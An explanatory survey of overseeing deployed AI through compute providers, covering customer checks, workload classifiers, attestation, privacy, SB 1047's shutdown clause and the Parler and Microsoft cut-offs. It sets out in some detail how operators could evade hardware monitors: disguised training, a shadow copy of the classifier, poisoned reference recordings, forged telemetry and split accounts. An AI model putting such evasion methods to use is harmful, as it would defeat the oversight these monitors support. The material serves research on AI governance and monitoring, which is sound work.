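# Control of access to computing power as a means of overseeing deployed AI systems

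## What is control of computing power, and how does it differ from control at the API?

Control of computing power covers any rule or device that limits who may use the specialised hardware on which AI models run, how much of it they may use, and for what. The best-known example, which concerns the building of new models, is the United States' October 2022 ban on selling the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Later proposals would extend this kind of control to models already in use. Because a model cannot run without hardware, the firm that supplies the hardware could keep records of a deployment, limit its size or end it. Control at the API, the more familiar way to oversee a model in use, means checking requests as they arrive at the company that runs the model.

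### How people train, run and reach a model

Current AI models are neural networks. In practice, each consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them to an input. During training, the developer passes enormous quantities of text or images through the network and adjusts the weights step by step so that its predictions improve. After that, anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The hardware takes a prompt, carries out the calculation that the weights define, and produces an output. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text until the answer is complete. Deployment is a broader term for putting a trained model to use, whether for the public, for paying customers or inside the company that built it.

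Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, performed in huge numbers and in parallel. Accelerators are chips built for this work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). "Compute" means both this hardware and time on it.

Training a model and running it require very different amounts of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, estimates that a single running copy of a large model uses perhaps a few dozen chips, while training one takes thousands or tens of thousands. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and together they use more computing power than training did. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload,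 and Google estimated that it took 60% of the energy its machine learning used in each year from 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they indicate only that inference uses more than training, not the current proportions. Deployment as a whole uses a great many accelerators, but a single deployment can be small enough to go unnoticed.

Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts to the company running the model and receive the outputs. Every request passes through the API, so the company can restrict use of the model there. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) group the options into blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, filtering outputs or removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting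 the model down.

They give a hypothetical case to show how precise this control can be. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and autonomous agents built on its model are then found in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. The firm that rents accelerators to the company could not have made that distinction, because it deals only with the AI company, and cutting off that company's computing power would cut off the emergency services along with the agents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that only developers can restrict some of a model's features, while a hardware supplier may share only the power to remove the model completely.

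### From the chip maker to the application

A deployed AI system depends on a chain of firms, starting with the chip makers. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Data-centre operators buy the chips and install them by the thousand in buildings with the necessary power, cooling and network connections. Cloud providers, which are often the same companies as the operators, rent out time on the chips. A model host loads a model's weights onto accelerators that it rents or owns, and answers requests. The application, such as a writing tool or a customer-service bot, sends the user's words to the host and displays the result.

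A chip maker can control access only by refusing a sale. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that nobody can recall an exported chip or control how its new owner uses it, whereas a firm that rents out the same chip can cut the customer off at any time and knows how much that customer is using. This is the main reason proposals for overseeing deployments focus on compute providers, the firms that make accelerators available, usually from data centres, to others or for their own AI work.

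How much a compute provider can do depends on who holds the weights and whose machines they run on. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** A developer serves its own model through its API | The developer | The developer, for one user or for all; also the firm that rents it the hardware, if there is one, by withdrawing the machines |
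| **B.** A cloud company hosts a developer's model behind the cloud's API | The cloud company, at whose servers the requests arrive; the developer only if the two have agreed on it | The cloud company, for one customer or for all; the developer as far as its contract allows |
| **C.** A customer runs open weights on rented accelerators | The customer; the compute provider only if it looks into the customer's data | The customer; the compute provider, by closing the account or switching off the machines |
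| **D.** An operator runs weights on hardware it owns | The operator | The operator; an outsider only by compelling the operator or by reaching the hardware, its power or its network |

In A, B and C, an application maker may sit between the user and the model, and can usually read the prompts too. The entries for B describe the technical position, which contracts can change in either direction. O'Brien and colleagues note that hosting arrangements between cloud companies and developers vary, and urge developers to contractually require any partner that holds the weights to implement their restrictions, which would be unnecessary if the developer had kept full control.

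Under C, the developer can no longer control how the model is used, because somebody has downloaded the published weights and no requests pass through the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues say outright that the restrictions they recommend are largely unenforceable for such models. The compute provider is the only outside party that can shut the model off under C, and under D there may be no such party. Stolen weights also fall under C or D, since a thief has to run them somewhere.

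How much this matters depends on how good the freely available models are. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, the capabilities that a developer can restrict through its API today will be available within about a year in models that someone can run under C or D, beyond that developer's control.

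Some of the largest developers serve their models from their own data centres, so the same company controls both the requests and the hardware. No outside supplier is then in a position to check the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that a company in both roles has an incentive to collude with itself, and suggests whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by a regulator as substitutes for the outside check.

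### Why hardware might serve as a lever

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI system, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people. They were thinking mainly of model development, and each property also applies to deployment, though less fully.

Large computing clusters are detectable. One that Amazon announced, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and storage. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Such buildings need permits and grid connections, and most are visible in satellite images, though some could be underground or inside other industrial sites. Satellite images do not show which models a data centre is running, which is a larger difficulty for overseeing deployments. The owner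 has to monitor its machines, separate AI work from the ordinary computing that most data centres also carry, and report what is running.

Compute is also excludable, which in economics means that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and while one customer occupies it, another cannot. Weights and algorithms are the opposite, because copying them leaves the original intact and nobody can recall a copy. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability is the property that matters most for arrangement C, because the accelerators running an open model still have an owner even though its weights cannot be recalled.

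The third property of computing power is that people can count it. Chips are separate units with published specifications for speed, memory and bandwidth. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which Egan and Heim note can be converted into a total number of operations, so regulators can set a threshold that firms can apply using records they already have. The count is harder to interpret for deployment than for training. More training compute fairly reliably yields a more capable model, while more inference compute means wider use. Sastry and colleagues concede that wide use tracks harm only loosely, because a few users or outputs may be far more dangerous than the rest.

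Finally, very few firms supply computing power. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at over 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing at the most advanced grades at about 90% in 2020. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China. These figures are from the early 2020s, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change. With so few suppliers, a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms. However, this concentration also gives those firms more power over everyone else, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of controlling computing power.

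Their paper gives only qualified support to using compute to police deployments. One of its central arguments is that individual copies of a model need so little hardware that regulators will struggle to find them all, so regulation has to reach back to development, where the hardware is conspicuous. Its more modest claim about deployment, which seems a reasonable starting point, is that compute governance will work less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to obtain, but can still help identify who has the largest capacity for inference.

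### Where the proposal came from

According to Sastry and colleagues, the idea of governing AI through its hardware goes back at least to 2018, when Tim Hwang was among the first to set out its significance. Proposals to do this through cloud companies took shape in the autumn of 2023. Egan and Heim pointed to a gap in American export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim proposed applying banking's "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish who a client is and who stands behind it, to cloud customers above a set amount of compute. They aimed to oversee the development of the most capable models. In a footnote, they put inference outside the paper's scope, described overseeing it as a possible future tool, and referred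 the reader to O'Brien and colleagues.

An appendix to O'Brien and colleagues' report, published at the end of September 2023, contains an early sketch of the idea for deployed models. Most large deployments run on cloud companies' clusters, they reasoned, so those companies could help detect a harmful deployment, identify who is behind it when the model is open and the operator anonymous, and shut it down. They compared this with websites that sell illegal drugs, where the authorities often cannot find the owner but can get the server switched off. They acknowledged that tracing an incident to a particular provider would take further technical work.

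Heim and colleagues developed the sketch into a full scheme in 2024. They give compute providers four roles: protecting the models on their machines from theft, recording who uses how much computing power, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforcing rules by withdrawing access. Several of their examples concern deployment, such as checking that a deployed model has any licence the law requires, or disabling a system that has begun to spread like a computer worm.

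The proposal comes from a small group of researchers. Heim co-wrote the KYC paper, the survey and the cloud scheme, and O'Brien and colleagues say their appendix draws heavily on his unpublished work. Agreement among these four texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups.

Heim and colleagues describe the scheme as a complement to rules on AI developers, not a replacement for them. They define a compute provider as a firm that offers hardware flexible enough for customers to run what they choose. This excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, although they add that the same four roles could help if a government wished to regulate those too. The definition fits arrangement C exactly and covers the firm that rents machines to a developer under A. They extend it to companies that use their own hardware for frontier AI, so it also covers the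 larger operators under D. It fits arrangement B awkwardly. A cloud company is a compute provider when it rents out a rack of accelerators but not when it sells answers from a model it hosts on an identical rack, even though in the second case it receives the prompts and can suspend a single customer.

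## What can a compute provider learn about a model that is running?

A firm that only rents out accelerators knows who pays, which machines the customer has and for how long, though it does not normally see prompts or answers. It can also measure how hard the chips work, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues examined what a provider could learn from such data about a workload, which is a computing task such as training a model or serving one to the public. They interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and reached the judgements in this table.

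| What the provider checks | Data it uses | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Names, payment details, identity documents, login addresses | Likely feasible for large customers, given a rigorous process |
| What kind of work is running | Chips and hours billed, power draw, network traffic, chip utilisation | Likely feasible for large training runs and large deployments |
| How many operations the work consumes | The same measurements | Feasible, by several methods |
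| Which code, model or data the customer uses | The code and data themselves, or a signed proof from the hardware | Impossible without reading the customer's data, unless confidential computing matures |

Apart from the customer's code and data, providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. The main exception is detailed readings of chip utilisation, which only some providers keep.

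### Establishing who the customer is

Every provider has its customers' names, billing addresses and card details, and many have tax numbers and government identity documents. Providers also log the IP addresses and devices customers use to sign in. Customers can fake much of this, so Heim and colleagues want providers to treat the largest accounts as banks treat risky clients. A bank may commission an intelligence report on such a client and trace its beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls it. These checks are expensive, but few customers rent enough hardware to warrant them.

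Egan and Heim built their know-your-customer scheme around a threshold, expressed as a total number of operations. The government would set it with the industry and revise it as training becomes more efficient. Most customers would never reach it. For those who do, the provider would have to verify their identity, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matches a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The government could also require the provider to refuse particular organisations. Egan and Heim wanted a team in the US Commerce Department to design the rules with the cloud companies and then enforce them.

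Their scheme was meant for model development. Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) said in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department, that it would also monitor large-scale deployment. But they supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which an American executive order had set for training a single model. A total suits a training run because the run ends, but a deployment has no natural end and will reach any total if it runs for long enough. A rule for deployments would have to count operations per day or per month.

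A customer could stay under the threshold by dividing its work among several providers. Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers who are near it. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want providers to tell the government every six months how much compute each region is renting, because a sudden rise in small orders from one country might mean that someone is splitting up a large one.

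If an open-weight model running on rented accelerators causes harm, investigators can start with the name from the compute provider's identity check. The check covers only the account holder, so when a developer rents the hardware, the provider still does not know who the developer's customers are.

### Telling a running model from a training run

Workload classification is the attempt to work out what a customer is using the machines for. The order itself gives a rough indication, since someone who rents tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a very fast network is probably training a large model. Activity on the machines gives more detailed evidence. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant load, send data between them in regular patterns, and exchange little with the internet. A model serving the public exchanges data with the outside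 world all day, and its load rises and falls with user demand.

One proposed procedure combines measurements with the customer's account. The provider lists the hardware configurations large enough to matter and records labelled examples of work on each. It uses these to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases. The customer declares what it intends to run, the classifier compares the declaration with the measurements, and staff follow up wherever the classifier is unsure.

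In 2024, the evidence that AI workloads can be classified came from research computers. On one dataset from MIT, classifiers distinguished between AI workloads from ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues treated this figure cautiously because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues also expected customers with something to hide to disguise their workloads, and did not solve that problem.

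### Tests against disguised workloads

Several experiments in 2026 examined the problem of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and traffic in and out of the chip. They did this for 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

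Training and inference both run the model forwards on some text. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period or do less training, but cannot avoid it.

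Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included idle pauses, imitations of cryptocurrency mining, and small amounts of training mixed into a lot of inference. When they tested the classifier on a family withheld from its training, it still averaged 95.2%. It did much worse against attackers who had studied an earlier version of it. One such attacker ran a copy of the classifier alongside the job and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. For unfamiliar disguises of this type, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. When the attacker spread training over several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of attempts, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable ways. Since frontier models need many chips, this result matters more for regulation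 than the failures on single GPUs.

False alarms are a more common problem. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If that rate held for each 30-second window, a single chip running only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A provider would have to wait for several flags in a row before acting, or make the classifier less sensitive and miss more training.

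These results also assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who does not control the underlying machine, but an operator who owns the hardware could forge the readings or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a method for such cases. The verifier gives the chip small puzzles and times the answers, and a delay suggests that the chip is busy with something else. The paper offers these timings as rough indicators of use and does not claim that they would withstand a determined cheat.

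In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified types of workload from a chip's power draw, without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings at ten million samples a second while the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each step, when the chip rewrites the weights, probably because memory speed limits this part of the work.

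The most effective disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model, a technique called low-rank adaptation, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. A classifier prepared for other disguises detected this one 48% to 88% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98%. They wrote the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

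A probe on every chip would be impractical in most data centres. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether a single meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference lacks this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. All the power data came from a model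 of a data centre, and the researchers had to build the inference part themselves and choose its amplitudes. The method needs to be tested in a real data centre before its detection rates are relied on.

The design most relevant to overseeing a deployment checks whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared. Kimpson (2026) tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. An inspector first records the chip's supply current during the permitted work, which in this test was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A monitor then raises an alarm when the current departs from those recordings, so nobody has to predict how an operator might cheat. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, under each of the five disguises tested. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference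 on the test day, typically within three seconds.

The monitor's weak point is the reference recordings that set its alarm level. If the operator trains during about 5% of them, the monitor misses the best-hidden training entirely. It also raises no alarms during permitted work, so the inspector has no reason to suspect a fault. The test used only one model, with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial service may run many far larger ones under changing loads, and each would need its own recordings. Kimpson reports a single false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

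All four experiments looked for hidden training. None looked for a deployment that somebody wanted to conceal, which would be harder to find. A customer who uses an open-weight model to write phishing messages need not disguise anything, since the chips behave as they do for any other customer running the same model. Rahman and Tajdari mention a system called WAVE that can distinguish between families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it identifies the type of computation, not the purpose of the answers. They report that its measurements make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, so a provider could not leave it switched on.

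Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers depend on a difference in hardware behaviour that could shrink as the two kinds of work converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because the model generates many answers between updates to its weights.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has used. The provider can calculate this from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and an assumed utilisation rate. It can also use the chips' own counters to measure memory traffic, network traffic or power draw. Heim and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Power alone, for example, is a poor guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

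Suppose a customer runs a model on 64 accelerators for one day. Each can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and on average they reach 30% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

64 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.66 × 10^21 operations.

A language model needs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter for each token it processes. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, which in many current models are only a fraction of the total. With 50 billion active parameters, each token takes about 10^11 operations. The customer could therefore have processed at most about 17 billion tokens that day, enough for about 33 million answers of 500 tokens each. But the same 64 chips would need about 165 years to reach the 10^26 operations that Heim and Egan supported as a threshold.

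The real number of generated tokens will be lower, often much lower. Some of the 17 billion tokens come from prompts. Long conversations also need extra operations to relate each token to earlier ones, which the rule of two operations per parameter leaves out. The largest reason is usually memory. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so its arithmetic speed limits that stage. But it must generate an answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. Kimpson notes that memory bandwidth limits this stage.

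For example, a model with 50 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs about 25 milliseconds to fetch the weights, but only about 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If it serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this waste by serving hundreds of users together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. How well this works depends on how many requests arrive at once and how long the conversations are. A provider that assumes 30% utilisation may therefore overstate the total several times over. The same can happen if it relies on a counter of how much of the time a chip was busy, since the counter may include time spent waiting for memory.

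The provider could learn little about the deployment even from an exact total of operations. It cannot convert operations into tokens without knowing the size of the model. A model with 5 billion active parameters could process about ten times as many tokens as one with 50 billion, using the same number of operations. The provider also cannot tell from the total whether the tokens went to a hospital or a fraudster. Heim and colleagues connect the scale of a deployment to risk only where the model is capable enough to do harm, so the provider has to find out which model is running to apply that condition.

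### Proving which model is running

Heim and colleagues propose that providers use confidential computing to learn about a running model. They reject reading the customer's files. Cloud companies promise not to look at customer data except to keep the machines working or when the law compels them, and customers would be unlikely to trust their model weights to a company that looked at their data for other reasons.

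Confidential computing runs a workload in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts data before it leaves this area, and the machine's owner cannot read what is inside, despite controlling everything else on the machine. Taken alone, this makes oversight harder, because the provider cannot inspect a suspicious workload, even under a court order. The provider still knows the customer's identity and bill, and can measure the power draw with a meter outside the protected area.

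The same hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. When software loads into the protected area, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if one bit of the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature. To identify a model, the software would also compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the signed statement. If that fingerprint matched the one for a licensed model, a regulator would learn that the licensed model is running without seeing the weights or any prompts.

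This works well for a customer who wants to prove compliance. It is much less useful for finding one who is not complying, because the fingerprint recognises only exact copies. If someone slightly alters an open-weight model, its fingerprint changes, and the regulator learns only that the model is not on the list. The customer could also run the licensed model on the attested machines and something else on others. To rule that out, the attested work would have to account for all the operations the customer's hardware performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such proposal, which uses compute accounting to prove that certain operations did not take place, and notes that the larger hardware design it belongs to is still at an early stage.

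Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have trusted execution environments, and by 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were offering confidential computing to their cloud customers. Heim and colleagues mention several organisations that were developing software to prove facts about a model to a regulator using this technology, but say that nobody had fully validated the techniques in commercial operation.

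The position in 2026 is better, though it depends on who is being checked. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI at the point of use. For 15 of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. That rating covers only whether the technology exists; Ansari assessed resistance to attack separately. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The threats Ansari considered included an operator who subverts attestation or lies about which model is running.

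Researchers are still developing proofs that cover more than a file's identity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters for computational activity. Their reports would be more credible because they provably came from the monitored hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with GPUs that the verifier cannot trust. A protected area secretly selects a few training steps, recomputes them and compares the results with what the GPU returned. It then certifies that every step it checked followed the declared procedure. The method was designed for training, and the equivalent for a deployed model would be to recompute a sample of its answers. Kimpson cites related work suggesting that this would help, since power readings leave much less room for hidden computation once a verifier can rerun the declared work.

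### The privacy objection

Customers may reasonably object to a provider that monitors their work and reports on it to the state. The objection is strongest where provider and customer are in different countries. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the American government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that a Chinese law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. A foreign company could well conclude that an American provider's records of its AI work would reach the American government. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual queries to a deployed model affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

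Heim and Egan reply that providers already record each customer's compute use for billing, so controls that rely on these records need not reduce privacy. Heim and colleagues would also limit the checks to the few customers who use very large amounts of compute, and would have the provider pass information to the government only when it had good reason to suspect a violation. The reply has some force when compared with control at the API, because a company that filters prompts has to process what people write, while a provider that counts chip-hours learns nothing about any individual user.

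This answer is less convincing for some parts of these proposals. A customer who accepted that the provider would count its chip-hours for billing has not agreed to have them reported to the authorities, and Heim and colleagues concede that providers would need to state any new use of technical data in their terms of service. The restriction to very large customers is also loose, since Heim and Egan want information about customers approaching the threshold and regional totals for everyone below it. If the restriction were strict, the checks would miss most deployments.

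How much a provider can learn depends on how finely it measures. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they record only physical effects such as heat and power, not weights or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp, who sampled ten million times a second, cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. A rule that allows providers to collect "technical data" would therefore have to specify which signals they may record and how often.

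## How could a provider limit or stop a deployment?

A compute provider controls its customers' access through the software that allocates its machines. The provider usually divides each server into virtual machines, which it can start, shrink, pause or delete without touching the hardware. Some customers rent whole servers and install all the software themselves, but Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network. It can therefore end a public service by stopping prompts from reaching the model.

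A stopped deployment is fairly easy to restart, because the operator only has to load the weights again. If a provider stops one by mistake, most of the harm is to people who needed the service while it was down.

### The available measures

The table lists measures that Heim and colleagues discuss, roughly from mildest to strongest, with triggers that they name or that follow from their examples.

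| Measure | Possible trigger | Effect on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse capacity until the customer shows a licence or proof that it has notified the government | An order large enough to need approval | The model does not start at that scale |
| Cap or slow capacity | Use beyond what the approval allows, or warning signs that need investigation | The model gives fewer or slower answers |
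| Suspend a workload pending review | Measurements that contradict what the customer declared | The service stops, but the provider can restore it |
| Switch the workload off | A confirmed breach, or a model that is doing harm | The service stops until the customer complies or moves elsewhere |
| Close the account | A serious or repeated breach, a refused licence, or a government blacklisting | All the customer's work with that provider stops |
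| Report the customer to the authorities | Reasonable grounds to suspect a violation | None directly, but prosecutors or regulators may act |

Refusing capacity does the least damage if the provider is wrong, because nobody depends on the service yet. But it is easy to get around, because a customer can rent machines for a lawful purpose and load a different model the next day. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep monitoring large customers after approving them.

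A cap limits how much a model can produce. Cutting the customer in the earlier example from 64 accelerators to 16 would reduce its maximum output from 17 billion tokens a day to about 4 billion, which is still enough for about 8 million answers a day. A cap would therefore help against harms that grow with volume, such as automated spam, but would do almost nothing to prevent a single answer that helps someone build a weapon.

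A report can accompany any of the other measures. Heim and colleagues also distinguish detection from enforcement. A provider may act on information from the police that its own measurements could not have supplied, and a breach it detects may lead to a fine while the service keeps running. This distinction is important for deployments because hardware measurements reveal little about what a model is being used for.

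### Stopping an account and stopping a model

Heim and colleagues distinguish two levels of enforcement. At the account level, a provider withdraws service from a customer, which they rated as highly feasible and already widely used. At the model level, a provider withdraws service only where a customer is running a particular model or a model is behaving dangerously. They judged this impossible in 2024 unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data, but thought further technical work might change that.

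A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A company rents 40 identical servers through one account and runs open-weight models on them (arrangement C). Thirty run a scheduling tool for hospitals. The other ten run a second model that only licensed operators may legally offer, and the company has no licence. A former employee tells the regulator, which orders the provider to stop the unlicensed model.

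The provider can see that one customer is running inference on 40 servers. If it stops all 40, the hospitals lose their scheduling tool. If it cuts the account to 30 servers, the company chooses which ten to give up, and it may well keep the unlicensed model running and let the hospitals wait. The provider could look for the internet address used to reach the unlicensed model and trace it to a machine, but this fails if the company sends all its traffic through one gateway or runs both models on every server. Even if the provider finds the right ten servers, the company can copy the weights to the other 30 within minutes.

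"Impossible" here means impossible while the provider keeps its ordinary privacy promises. A court order to open the company's files might resolve the question, unless the company uses confidential computing.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model or disable a worm-like system. Both generally require enforcement at the model level, which they judge to be infeasible. A provider could still do either by closing the whole account, which would be enough if the account runs nothing else. This difficulty applies only to rented hardware. A cloud company that hosts models itself (arrangement B) loads the weights, knows which machines hold them, and can withdraw one model while leaving the others running.

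### The shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature voted to require anyone operating a "computing cluster" to be able to cut off a customer. The requirement appeared in one section of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047), which mainly concerned the developers of the largest models. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by a very fast network, that could train AI models and perform at least 10^20 operations a second.

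These operators would have had to find out who a large customer was, how it paid, and whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill. They would also have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of "any resources being used to train ...".

The clause covers deployments because it includes the word "operate", and it applies whoever developed the model, which would have been useful for open-weight models. The bill separately required developers to be able to shut down their own models, but only the copies they still controlled. Once a customer had downloaded a model and was running it on a rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have had the shutdown duty.

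The clause applied to resources, so an operator could have complied with account-level enforcement alone. In the invented case, it would have satisfied the bill by switching off all 40 servers, which would also have cut off the hospitals. The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting down a model, but the section on clusters did not require this of operators. That section also did not specify when an operator had to use its new capability, whereas developers had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would shut down.

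The duty would have applied to few deployments. It arose only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which until 2027 meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill set no period for counting operations, but a deployment as small as the earlier example would not reach that threshold in a century. The penalties for operators were small for customers of that size, at most $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

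Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and California adopted a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists developers' shutdown requirement for covered models among the provisions that lawmakers left out, after critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Lawmakers seem to have dropped the duty on computing cluster operators too, since the California Legislature's summary of SB 53 covers incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but mentions no obligation on private clusters.

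Other states do not appear to have revived the clause either. The nearest equivalent is in a draft of a 2025 Montana bill, which included a shutdown duty for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The duty applied to whoever deployed the system, not to firms that only rent out hardware.

### Amazon and Parler, Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Cloud companies already cut off customers under their contracts, without any such law. Two well-documented cases involve ordinary cloud services more than AI models, but they show how a provider learns what a customer is doing.

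Parler, a social network popular with conservatives in the United States, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, from 2018. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Amazon said that around the time of the 2020 election it received reports that Parler was failing to remove posts that incited violence, and that it raised the matter repeatedly. Parler replied that it first heard of a serious breach of contract only hours before it lost service.

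On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. On 9 January, Amazon emailed Parler that it would suspend Parler's account, and it did so the following night. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

Amazon gave the court examples of such posts. It did not need to search private files to find them, because Parler's users had written them for other people to read. Prompts to a deployed AI model and its answers, however, are normally visible only to the user and the operator.

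The Microsoft case is closer to that situation. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

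In that message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explains how the company reached its decision. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

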